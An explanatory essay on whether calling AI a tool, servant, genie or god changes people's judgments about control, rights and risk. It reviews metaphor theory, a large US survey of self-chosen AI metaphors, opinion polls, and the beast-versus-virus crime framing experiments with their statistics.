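# Servant, tool and deity metaphors for AI and their effect on judgments about control, rights and risk

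## What a metaphor suggests and how its effect is measured

A metaphor for artificial intelligence (AI) describes it as something else, such as a tool, a servant, a genie or a god. Engineers, journalists and politicians use these metaphors partly because few people know how the systems work and a familiar comparison is quicker than an explanation. Researchers in linguistics and psychology want to know whether the choice of metaphor affects people's judgments about control (who should direct or restrain AI), rights (what people owe it) and risk (how dangerous it is). If it does, people who hear AI called a servant should make different judgments from people who hear it called a god.

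A metaphor for AI raises three separate questions. The first is what it implies, which anyone can work out by analysis. The second is whether people who favour the metaphor also hold certain attitudes, which takes a survey to find out. The third is whether hearing the metaphor causes those attitudes, which takes an experiment because answering the first two questions does not answer it.

### One system, three descriptions

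Suppose a city uses an AI system to dispatch its ambulances. The system reads emergency calls, predicts traffic and picks which crew goes where. Three newspapers describe the same system differently. One calls it a tool in the dispatchers' hands, another calls it their tireless servant, and a third calls it a god that watches over the whole city.

A tool has no aims of its own. An essay from Aberystwyth University contrasts the fixed functions of tools with the purposes of autonomous beings, and most of what the tool metaphor suggests follows from that contrast. Whoever holds the tool controls it, so the dispatchers answer for a bad decision, or the manufacturer does if the product was defective. Nobody owes a tool anything, so the city can scrap it without wronging it. The risks are misuse, bad design and carelessness, as with a chainsaw. Some tools are very dangerous, but the metaphor leaves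 out the possibility that the system itself works against its users. In the Japanese tales of *tsukumogami*, which Psychiatric Times (2025) retells in connection with AI, tools acquire souls after a hundred years of use and may take revenge on their owners, but by then they have aims and are no longer tools in the sense used here.

The servant metaphor has less clear implications. In *Politics*, Aristotle classed the servant as a kind of tool. He wrote that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man, and that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. On this reading, "servant" suggests much the same as "tool", except that a good servant also anticipates its master's wishes, so the dispatchers can leave it to work on its own.

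But the look-out man is a person, and anyone who can serve can also be wronged, which raises a question about rights that does not come up for a rudder. Aristotle reports that some of his contemporaries thought mastery over slaves contrary to nature and therefore unjust, and he argues against them at length. A servant can also revolt. Aristotle complained that slaves grow insolent under lax masters and plot against harsh ones, and his examples include the Penestae, who often attacked the Thessalians, and the Helots, who attacked the Spartans. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) finds the same worry in talk of AI. It argues that people think servitude is incompatible with having a mind, and that many presume AI research is heading towards minds, which will want to be free.

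A reader who sees the ambulance system called a "servant" may conclude that it needs little supervision, because servants obey, or a great deal, because servants plot. The same reader may decide that the city owes it nothing because of its low status, or that the city is exploiting it. Both sets of associations are old and widespread. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, a survey of 300 fictional and nonfictional works, sorts what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear, and in all four pairs control separates the hope from the fear. One pair joins the hope that AI will give its owners power over others to the fear that it will turn on them.

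The deity metaphor can also be read in two ways. On one reading, a god knows more than the dispatchers do, so they should defer to it. Control then passes from people to the system, and human interference is the main risk. This reading assumes that a powerful being is also good, which is doubtful. Aristotle discussed a similar assumption in the argument over slavery, where some held that superior power only goes with superior excellence and others saw only the rule of the stronger. A reader who rejects the assumption is left with something all-powerful and possibly hostile that nobody can restrain once it exists, so the sensible policy is to restrain it early or not to build it. The metaphor is odd when applied to rights, because people may owe a god worship but hardly protection, and the more pressing question is what the god will grant to people.

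Both metaphors therefore support more than one prediction. The hypothesis that calling AI a servant will make people think it safer, for example, assumes one reading of "servant". If researchers do not say in advance which reading they expect, any result will seem to confirm that the metaphor matters.

### Source, target and entailment

The standard account of how a metaphor leads people to conclusions comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. In *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980), they treated metaphor as a way of conceiving one kind of thing in terms of another, and only secondarily as a way of talking. Their best-known example is time as money. Because money is a limited resource, people who think of time as money will also think of time as a limited resource, something to budget, spend or waste. A conclusion that follows from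 a metaphor in this way is called an entailment.

*The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) describes a metaphor as a set of correspondences between a target, the thing under discussion, and a source, the thing people borrow from. When people speak of love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to the vehicle, their common goals to destinations and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. If one lover says "we're stuck", both can reason from what they know about stuck vehicles. They can try to get moving again, stay in the car and give up on arriving, or get out. Each option has a counterpart in the relationship that nobody had to spell out.

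The ambulance system can be mapped in the same way. Under the servant metaphor, the system corresponds to the servant, the dispatchers to the master, their instructions to orders and an unexpected decision to disobedience. People know that a master may discipline a disobedient servant, dismiss it or ask whether the order was fair. Disciplining the servant corresponds to retraining the system, and dismissing it to replacing the system. The question of whether the order was fair also carries over, although it has no equivalent for a faulty tool. Under the deity metaphor, the system corresponds to the god and the citizens to mortals, but nothing corresponds to the company that built the system, because gods are not usually thought of as manufactured. A reader who thinks in these terms may never ask what the company should be held responsible for.

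Lakoff and Johnson held that a metaphor transfers only part of the source's structure, and that each one "hides more than it highlights". Lakoff also allowed that the knowledge a metaphor evokes may vary from person to person. This variation matters much more for servant and god metaphors than for love as a journey, since one reader may think of a loyal butler and another of a slave revolt.

In *Metaphors We Live By* (2003 edition), Lakoff and Johnson discuss President Carter's declaration that the energy crisis was "the moral equivalent of war". The war metaphor brought with it an enemy, a threat to national security and a call for sacrifices, and they conclude that it amounted to a licence for policy change. This is plausible, but they argued mainly from the wording of ordinary language. Analysing wording can show which conclusions a metaphor makes available, but not how many people draw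 them.

### Literal claims, emphasis and labels

Not every striking description of AI is a metaphor, and experiments that mix metaphors with other things are hard to interpret.

A literal claim puts a thing in a category the speaker thinks it belongs to. *Metaphors We Live By* points out that arguments are not a subspecies of war, so talk of attacking an opponent's position is metaphorical. The line is harder to draw with AI. Many engineers would say that AI is a tool and mean it literally. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, treats "thinking machine" as a metaphor that shapes people's expectations, but someone who believes that machines think will take it as a literal description. Experimenters need to keep the facts constant when they vary the metaphor. If the text that calls the ambulance system a god also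 mentions that nobody can switch it off, readers learn a new fact, and any change in their judgments may come from that fact rather than the metaphor.

A change of emphasis picks out one true feature of a thing and leaves out others. The book's example is a dinner guest whom the host can introduce as a renowned cellist or as a Marxist. Both descriptions are true, and neither describes the guest in terms of another kind of thing, as a metaphor would. "The system that cut ambulance waiting times" and "the system that replaced twelve dispatchers" differ in the same way. They might well change opinion more than any metaphor, but they would do so by selecting facts.

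A metaphor can serve only as a label, as when a company names its product Butler and nobody reasons about it as a butler. Evidence that this distinction matters comes from experiments with texts that call crime a beast or a virus. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) report that neither word affected opinion when people thought about it separately from the story about crime, or when it came at the end of the story. Their explanation is that a metaphor works by giving readers a pattern into which they fit the details as they read, so a word that comes after the details is too late to have this effect.

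### From correlation to experiment

The simplest way to study metaphors is to ask people for theirs. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) did this with thousands of Americans in *From tools to thieves* and found that people who likened AI to a god tended to trust it more. There are at least three possible explanations. The comparison may make people more trusting. People who already trust AI, perhaps because they rely on it for advice, may choose a more flattering comparison. Or a third factor, such as a run of good experiences with a chatbot, may lead to both. Participants wrote down their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, but this does not rule out that trust came first, because it may have formed years before the survey.

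A framing experiment avoids this problem by assigning each person at random to one version of a text, so participants don't choose the metaphor. With enough people, the groups will contain about the same mix of enthusiasts, engineers and worried people, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky compare this to an experiment that varies soil moisture for pea plants, where nobody needs to know what each plant would have done otherwise.

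To test these metaphors on the ambulance system, researchers would first write versions of a description that are identical except for the opening, which calls the system a servant in one version and a god in another. The shared sentences need to be open to interpretation. A page of technical specifications would leave very little for readers to interpret differently. The crime report that Thibodeau and Boroditsky used says that the city had been "in good shape" with "no obvious vulnerabilities", phrases that readers can take one way if they are thinking of a beast and another way if they are thinking of a virus.

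Most designs add a comparison group that reads a neutral text or no text. Without it, researchers can tell that the servant and god groups differ, but not which metaphor changed people's judgments. However, leaving out metaphors does not make a text neutral. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people how severe various phrases made crime seem, on a scale from 0 to 100, "beast" averaged about 80, "virus" 78 and the intended neutral term, "problem", 58. If a "beast" group and a "problem" group gave different answers, the difference might come from how serious the crime sounded rather than from the metaphor. "Horrific problem" was rated about as severe as the metaphors, but people found it a much more ordinary phrase. In AI experiments, "software" has a similar defect because it already suggests a tool.

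Before the main experiment, researchers should ask people which answers fit which metaphor, because researchers' own intuitions are a poor guide. Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 242 people the crime report without either metaphor and had them match policies to "beast" and to "virus", then rate each policy on a scale from social reform (0) to law enforcement (100). Four of the five policies scored about the same as in 2011, but neighbourhood watch programmes had fallen from 59 to 37, closer to reform. Because of that one change, the answers in the main experiment seemed to show the opposite of the predicted effect when scored with the 2011 ratings, but agreed with the theory when scored with the new ones.

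There are good reasons to use the new ratings, since they date from the same months as the answers, and a second experiment without the ambiguous policy also found the predicted effect. A sceptic can still ask whether anyone would have collected new ratings if the old ones had given the expected result. Preregistration is meant to address this kind of doubt. Before seeing any data, researchers file a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the questions, the scoring and the grounds for excluding participants. For a servant or deity metaphor, the plan should also commit them to one of the two readings.

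Finally, the participants read their text and give their judgments. Control, rights and risk each need a separate question, such as whether a human dispatcher should approve every decision, whether it matters for the system's own sake how the staff treat it, and how likely the system is to cause serious harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on wording that gives AI human capacities, asked among other things who should bear responsibility for harms and whether humans risk losing control over AI. Participants answered both before and after reading, which shows how far each person moved. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe a drawback of asking twice. Some people will repeat their first answer to be consistent, and others will change it because they suppose that is why they are being asked again.

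### How many people an experiment needs

An effect size measures how large a difference is, regardless of how many people took part. For choices between options, a common effect size is *w*, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced.

Say that two equal groups read about the ambulance system, and that 60% of one group and 45% of the other want a human to approve every decision. If the wording made no difference, both groups would stand at 52.5%. The measure *w* captures how far the actual answers lie from that no-difference pattern. As shares of all participants, the four possible combinations of group and answer come to 30%, 20%, 22.5% and 27.5%. With no difference they would be 26.25%, 23.75%, 26.25% and 23.75%. Each share is therefore off by 3.75 points, or 0.0375. Square that, divide it by the expected share, add up the four results and take the square root:

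*w* = √(0.0375²/0.2625 + 0.0375²/0.2375 + 0.0375²/0.2625 + 0.0375²/0.2375) ≈ 0.15

By Cohen's rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. A gap of 15 percentage points would be very large in an election, but it counts as a fairly small effect by this standard.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 7.85/*w*² participants. For the 15-point gap, that is about 350, or 175 in each group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky similarly used *w* values of 0.17 and 0.15 from earlier experiments to calculate that they needed 150 to 200 people per group. They recruited 650 for each experiment because they expected to exclude up to a quarter.

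Detecting a gap a third of the size requires a sample nine times as large. A gap of 5 points gives a *w* of about 0.05, for which the formula gives a sample of about 3,100 people.

If a study has 50 people in each group and the true gap is 15 points, it has about one chance in three of detecting the gap. Even a 60% to 44% split in the sample would not be statistically significant. If both groups came out at 50%, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. A null result from such a study is therefore compatible with no effect, a modest effect or an effect larger than most metaphor researchers would hope to find. The same result from 3,100 people in total would be informative, because the margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way.

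Small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. With 50 people per group, a gap is significant only if it is about 20 percentage points or more. If the true gap is 5 points, a significant result would overstate it at least about fourfold.

Even a very large study of servant or deity metaphors can miss a real effect by comparing only average answers. If calling AI a "god" makes half the readers more trusting and the other half equally more afraid, the average stays the same even though every reader's view has changed. To detect this, researchers have to check whether the answers have become more spread out, or ask readers what sort of god they had in mind.

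## The metaphors Americans choose for AI

Cheng and colleagues let participants choose their own metaphors for AI. An experimenter who supplies one, such as servant or god, may pick a comparison that participants would never make themselves. The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, surveying roughly 1,000 a month in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had participants complete the sentence "AI is like … because …" in their own words, telling them that there were no wrong answers.

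Some participants might have asked a chatbot for a metaphor, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting, asked ChatGPT the question 100 times and threw out 276 answers that closely resembled one of its replies. They ended up with 11,790 metaphors.

Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but the figures in their appendix seem inconsistent with that. The average participant was 37.6 years old, and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. In the first month, about 15% were 55 or older, compared with 38% of American adults.

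Prolific users also differ from other Americans in ways that age and education don't capture. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Prolific users and to 1,099 people whom the polling company Ipsos recruited to match the population. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Among the Prolific users, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos group. The Prolific users also saw less risk in AI and showed less moral concern for it. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of this gap, so weighting the answers by such characteristics would probably not remove it. Cheng and colleagues collected their metaphors from a young, educated part of the public that uses AI a lot.

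### Twenty groups and no servants

To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then found 50 clusters, containing about 80% of the answers. The researchers merged these by hand into twenty groups. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients, and named the result "synthesizer". They then added each leftover answer to the nearest group if it was close enough, which brought the twenty groups to about 10,600 answers, or 90% of the total. The number, names and boundaries of the groups are partly a matter of judgment.

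The largest groups of metaphors were tools such as calculators or Swiss Army knives (10%), brains (10%), search engines (9%) and assistants (8%). Genies made up 4% (498 people), gods 1% (141) and thieves 0.5% (57).

No group of metaphors emerged for servants or slaves. At least some people with similar metaphors were placed under "assistant", a group that also covers employees. One of them chose a maid, and added that AI needs someone to oversee it and should not be "the boss". Another chose a factory worker who has learned to sort parts by quality. An assistant takes orders, as a servant does, but also earns a wage and can resign, so the comparison doesn't raise the question of whether the arrangement itself is unjust.

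The study's design may explain why no servant group appeared. The question was about how AI works, which invites comparisons with mechanisms, whereas "servant" describes a relationship. People might have answered differently if asked what AI is *to them*. Clustering also tends to hide rare answers, so a few dozen answers like "butler" or "valet" could easily have been grouped with the 941 assistant answers. The absence of a servant group is decent evidence that Americans seldom use the word unprompted, but poor evidence about whether they expect AI to obey.

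Of the common answers, the genie is the closest to a servant, though it is also a supernatural power. One participant wrote that the genie in Aladdin "does what it is told no matter the consequences". Whoever holds the lamp controls the genie, as with a tool or a servant, but a genie can do harm without revolting. It can carry out a badly worded wish to the letter, and its master can't check the work halfway through because no human understands how a genie does anything. The metaphor also raises a question about rights, because the genie is a captive, and in Disney's film Aladdin uses his last wish to set it free.

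Not all 498 answers have this structure, because the group also includes wizards and fortune tellers, whom nobody commands. One participant chose the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz* and predicted that AI would eventually control everything from behind the scenes. The 4% therefore includes people who don't think of AI as an obedient granter of wishes.

The god group is just as mixed. Some participants meant only that AI knows everything or is everywhere. One warned that people underestimate "how powerful Godlike intelligence really is" and ranked AI just behind nuclear proliferation as a threat to human existence. Another described a deity that has enough data to make large-scale decisions but lacks the empathy to make them fair to individuals. Both readings of the deity metaphor therefore appear among people who came up with it themselves.

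The god group is probably friendlier than supernatural comparisons as a whole, because devils and the Antichrist went into a separate group of 78 folklore characters. That group also included fairy godmothers and a golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, who in the participant's words "will inevitably turn on its creator".

### Scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence

To compare such different answers, Cheng and colleagues gave each one three scores. The score for human-likeness relies on pronouns. The researchers blank out the word "AI" in an answer and have a language model estimate which words would fit the gap. They then compare the probability of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", with that of non-human ones, such as "it":

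*A* = log (*P*(human pronouns) / *P*(non-human pronouns))

"AI is a teacher" becomes "___ is a teacher". Suppose the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 60% and "it" 5%. The ratio is 12, and its natural logarithm, the score *A*, is about 2.5. For "___ is a calculator", the probabilities might be 1% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.02 and a score of about −3.9. An answer counts as anthropomorphic if *A* is above zero, which means the model gives human pronouns a higher probability than non-human ones.

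This avoids asking people whether they think of AI as human, since many would say no but still treat it like a person. But the score measures which pronoun sounds natural in a sentence, and that depends partly on grammar. Someone who writes "AI is like a god because it knows everything" has probably made "it" fit the gap better, regardless of what they think about gods.

The scores for warmth and competence use word lists. For warmth, the researchers took words that earlier research had found to be strongly associated with warmth or coldness. They averaged the embeddings of each set and subtracted the cold average from the warm one. The result is a direction that runs from cold to warm, and an answer's warmth is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction:

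warmth = cos(answer, warm average − cold average)

The score is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Competence is scored the same way with its own list of words. The two lists have 6,180 words in total.

The scoring method seems to respond to an answer's vocabulary and to miss idiom and sarcasm. "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both received positive scores for warmth, while a comparison with a dog that can be loving but may suddenly bite was scored as cold and incompetent. Averaging over thousands of answers partly cancels random errors of this kind, but it would not remove a systematic one. All twenty groups had a positive average for competence, and only thieves had a negative average for warmth. Gods were among the four warmest groups, along with friends, assistants and teachers. The positive connotations of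 religious words may partly explain this, since one answer in the group described a god that lacked empathy.

### Changes from 2023 to 2024

The share of anthropomorphic answers rose by 34% over the period, relative to its starting level. Average warmth rose by 41% and average competence fell by 8%, although percentage changes mean little on a scale that runs through zero. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child, a robot or a god, and fewer compared it to a computer, a synthesizer, a search engine or a mirror. Comparisons to tools and genies showed no clear trend.

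Cheng and colleagues tested each trend by correlating the monthly figures with time. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 for a perfect decline to 1 for a perfect rise. With only twelve months, chance produces an *r* beyond about 0.58 in either direction one time in twenty. The decline in computer metaphors (*r* = −0.92) and the rise in teacher and friend metaphors (both about 0.75) are well past that threshold. The rise in god metaphors (about 0.65) is only just past it and rests on about a dozen answers a month. Because the researchers tested twenty groups, we would expect about one to pass the threshold by chance.

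The mix of participants also changed: between the first month and February 2024, the share of women rose from 49% to 58%, and the share of white participants fell from 74% to 56%. Women and non-white participants used more anthropomorphic metaphors on average, so this shift may explain part of the rise in those metaphors.

All these answers also predate September 2024. Pew surveys found that 49% of American adults used chatbots by 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). People with more experience of AI may well choose different metaphors.

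### Which metaphors go with trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated three statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5: that AI will produce accurate output, that it will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be "safe and secure to use". Participants also answered five questions about adopting AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. These measured their willingness to rely on its information, depend on its decisions, give it personal information, let it use their data and share their feelings with it.

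Cheng and colleagues analysed the answers with regressions, which estimate how much an outcome differs with one variable while holding the others constant. The table shows the results for the metaphors most relevant here. Each figure is the difference in points from people with similar characteristics whose answers fitted none of the twenty groups, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

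| Metaphor | People | Trust (1–5) | Willingness to adopt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Brain | 1,187 | 0.15* | 0.23* |
| Search engine | 1,029 | −0.10* | −0.15* |
| Assistant | 941 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Genie | 498 | −0.02 | −0.15* |
| Synthesizer | 411 | −0.22* | −0.39* |
| God | 141 | 0.16* | 0.40* |
| Thief | 57 | −0.60* | −0.69* |

People who chose a god or a brain trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it, and people who chose a thief were much lower on both measures. The estimated difference in trust for people who chose a god is imprecise. It is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which implies a margin of error of 0.12 to 0.16 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The estimate is also small compared with the gap in trust between the lightest and heaviest users of AI tools, which was 1.54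 points, almost ten times as large.

Knowing which metaphor a person chooses for AI only slightly improves predictions of their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, once their demographics and AI use are known. Demographics (including age, sex and race), AI use and the survey date explained 12% of the variance in trust and 10% of the variance in willingness to adopt. Adding the twenty metaphors increased these figures by 3 and 2 percentage points, a small effect by Cohen's conventions for regressions.

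The scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence came last and added another 6 and 5 points. This is less impressive than it looks, because participants had also written down a reason for their metaphor, and the warmth score reflects praise in that reason as well as the metaphor itself. One participant compared AI to a wise old friend who "can give very helpful advice". That is already a favourable opinion of AI, so it is unsurprising that people who express one go on to say that they trust it.

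Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god, and advise designers and company leaders to be careful with figurative language. They also worry that the genie metaphor encourages overreliance, especially among women and non-white people, who used it more often. Their regressions give little support to this worry. People who chose a genie trusted AI about as much as people who chose a tool, and were slightly less willing to adopt it. Their advice also depends on metaphors causing attitudes, which the researchers acknowledge their data cannot establish.

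Another limitation is that trust and willingness to adopt AI are not judgments about control, rights or risk. Agreeing that AI is safe and secure is close to judging its risk, and depending on its decisions is close to giving up control, but both concern people's own use of AI. Someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes and still want the government to restrain more powerful systems. None of the eight questions was about what people owe AI.

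The metaphors people choose for AI probably have some connection to their policy views. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that trust in AI systems helps to predict support for policies such as slowing AI development or banning data centres, as do trust in government, trust in the industry and perceived risk. However, if metaphors account for only a few per cent of the variation in trust, and trust is one of several influences on policy views, metaphors can have very little effect on those views through trust. A strong effect on views about control would have to be more direct.

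### Attitudes to risk, control and rights

Surveys that ask about these judgments directly give an idea of what a metaphor would have to change.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally both. A year earlier the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%. In August 2024, when Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting their mostly warm metaphors, only 11% of Americans were more excited than concerned. People can evidently describe AI warmly and still worry about it, although differences between the samples may also explain some of the contrast.

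The Pew question measures a general mood. It doesn't distinguish people who fear that criminals will misuse AI, which fits the tool metaphor, from people who fear that AI will turn on its users, which fits the servant metaphor. An experiment could greatly change people's reasons for concern without changing the 52% figure.

Questions about the pace of AI development are closer to policy. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar results from a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In that poll, 64% thought development was too fast, with 76% of Democrats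 and 54% of Republicans holding that view.

The two polls found similar majorities but differed on the other answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, a combined 14 points more than in Pew's, and almost nobody was unsure. Pew's "not sure" option more likely explains the difference, by drawing people away from the other two answers, though opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the polls. If the option explains the difference, a routine change in answer options affected responses about as much as the 15-point gap in the ambulance example, and experimenters need to keep the options identical across groups.

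Americans are closest to agreement on control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 respondents to the AP-NORC poll called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. In an experiment where 80% of the comparison group already want human control, a metaphor can raise support by at most 20 points, and one that frightens people may only make them hold the same opinion more firmly. A question that involves a trade-off would be more sensitive, such as whether a human should approve every ambulance dispatch even if that slows it down.

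The consensus also leaves open which humans should be in control, and the tool, servant and deity metaphors do imply different answers to that question. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), which covers the Pew survey from February, reports that 67% distrust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust companies to manage it responsibly.

How much control people want depends on the kind of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow the development of AI in general but not stop it. But in late 2024, 66% of the Ipsos sample that Pauketat and colleagues surveyed supported a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings or experiences. The comparable figures were 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs these surveys as part of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and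 Sentience (AIMS) series. AIMS counts "somewhat agree" as support and leaves out people with no opinion, so the share of all adults who favour a ban is somewhat lower.

Among Prolific users, support for the ban was only 57%. This 9-point gap means that a framing experiment that recruits everyone from Prolific may misestimate the level of support in the country. It doesn't bias the comparison between the experiment's groups, because they all come from the same pool. However, Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades Prolific users may persuade the general population less.

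Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report that in the 2023 wave of AIMS, 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and about one in five believed some AI was already sentient. In the 2024 wave, 17% of the Ipsos group believed this, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. The question about legal rights assumes the AI is sentient, so it doesn't measure whether people think any AI is. A servant metaphor might affect either judgment. It could suggest to the 38% who were unsure that some AI is sentient, or it could change what people think a sentient AI deserves. An experiment that measured only views on the rights of sentient AI would miss the first effect.

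Support for a ban on sentient AI is harder to interpret. Some people may want a ban because they think a sentient machine would be dangerous, and others because they think creating one would be cruel. The servant metaphor can encourage either belief, depending on how people read it. If the metaphor increased support for a ban, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons to learn whether it had changed their view of the risk or of what AI is owed.

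## Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that metaphors change people's views on policy comes from experiments in which participants read about crime in a fictional city called Addison, described as either a "beast" or a "virus", and then say what the city should do. Writers on AI sometimes cite the result as if it were settled. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, opens with it as an illustration, including a diagram in which "beast" pushes both people and language models towards punishment and "virus" pushes them towards prevention and reform. The text adds that the influence of metaphors on human decisions is complex, which understates the dispute. A follow-up in 2014 found no effect, and whether the original finding holds depends largely on how one classifies neighbourhood watch programmes.

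### The Addison experiments

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how to deal with a real wild beast or virus in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find the source and stop the spread, for instance with hygiene campaigns. Thibodeau and Boroditsky expected readers to apply the same plans to crime.

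In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report on crime in the city of Addison. One version called crime a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other called it a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties) and reform (better schools, a stronger economy). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who read the beast version and 56% of the answers from students who read the virus version.

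In the next experiment, the two versions of the report differed by only one word, opening with either "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or the same sentence with "virus". Both went on to say that Addison had been in good shape five years earlier, but its defence systems had weakened, it now had more than 55,000 criminal incidents a year, and worse might follow if it did not regain its strength. Among 253 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group suggested enforcement. Many simply asked for more police, who might either arrest people or work with the community, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked participants what a police officer's role was. After they used those answers to reclassify the vague suggestions, the figures were 59% and 37%.

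The gap disappeared when participants only named a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. In the "beast" group, 64% suggested enforcement, compared with 65% in the "virus" group.

When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, 3% of the students and 7% of the online participants picked the metaphor, and most picked the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that metaphors influence people without their noticing. However, the word could have produced an 18-point gap by changing the answers of only about 18 readers in 100. The other 82 may have been right that the statistics decided their answers.

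### Choosing from a list

An open question shows what comes to mind first, which may not be what people think is best. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave participants a list of policies:

- more street patrols
- longer prison sentences
- school reform and after-school programmes
- welfare programmes and job creation
- neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach

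They counted patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch as enforcement, and the other two as reform. They had doubts about neighbourhood watch and used it in only two of the three framing experiments.

To check what people think the metaphors imply, the researchers also told 226 people that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and had them guess which policy each official supported. Participants matched the beast official with patrols or prison 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the virus official. Most people can match each metaphor to its policy when they see the two side by side.

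Each participant in the three framing experiments saw only one metaphor. Among all 939 participants, 42% of the beast group and 31% of the virus group ranked an enforcement policy first. The *w* values of 0.17 and 0.15 mentioned earlier come from the two experiments with five options. The split between enforcement and reform alone gives slightly lower values, about 0.15 and 0.11.

Only 3% of those asked said the metaphor had influenced their choice. Some people may prefer to cite statistics to look rational, so in two experiments the researchers tested memory instead, asking participants to fill in the missing word in the opening sentence. About half (47%) remembered "beast", "virus" or something close. The metaphor had about the same effect whether or not people remembered it: 54% of choices fitted the metaphor among those who did, and 56% among those who didn't. This is better evidence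 of covert influence than people's own accounts of what swayed them, though someone can notice a word, be influenced by it while reading and forget it a minute later.

Some details of the design seem to have affected the answers more than the metaphor did. In the two experiments with the same five options, 76% of participants chose enforcement in one and 39% in the other, although the proportion of Republicans was similar. The main difference in procedure was that one group dragged their choices into a box and the other rearranged a list. This doesn't bias the comparison between beast and virus, but it suggests that the percentages are not a reliable measure of what the public wants.

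The metaphors had less effect on Republicans. In the 2013 experiments, reading "beast" instead of "virus" raised support for enforcement by 12 points among Democrats and 13 among Independents, and lowered it by 3 points among Republicans. With only 155 Republican participants, the difference between Republicans and the others was statistically significant only after Thibodeau and Boroditsky added data from two of their 2011 experiments. They doubt that Republicans resist framing in general. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, calling a carbon charge an "offset" rather than a "tax" made Republicans much more willing to support it, while Democrats supported it either way. A more likely explanation is that Republicans tend to have firm views on crime, and people with firm views are harder to sway.

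### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that a single word had caused the effect. It might also depend on other metaphors in the report, such as "in good shape" and "regain its strength". They wrote a plainer version in which the city had been "secure" and its security measures had become "less successful". They also added a comparison condition that called crime a "problem" instead of a beast or a virus. Each of the three conditions appeared with and without the supporting metaphors, which made six versions.

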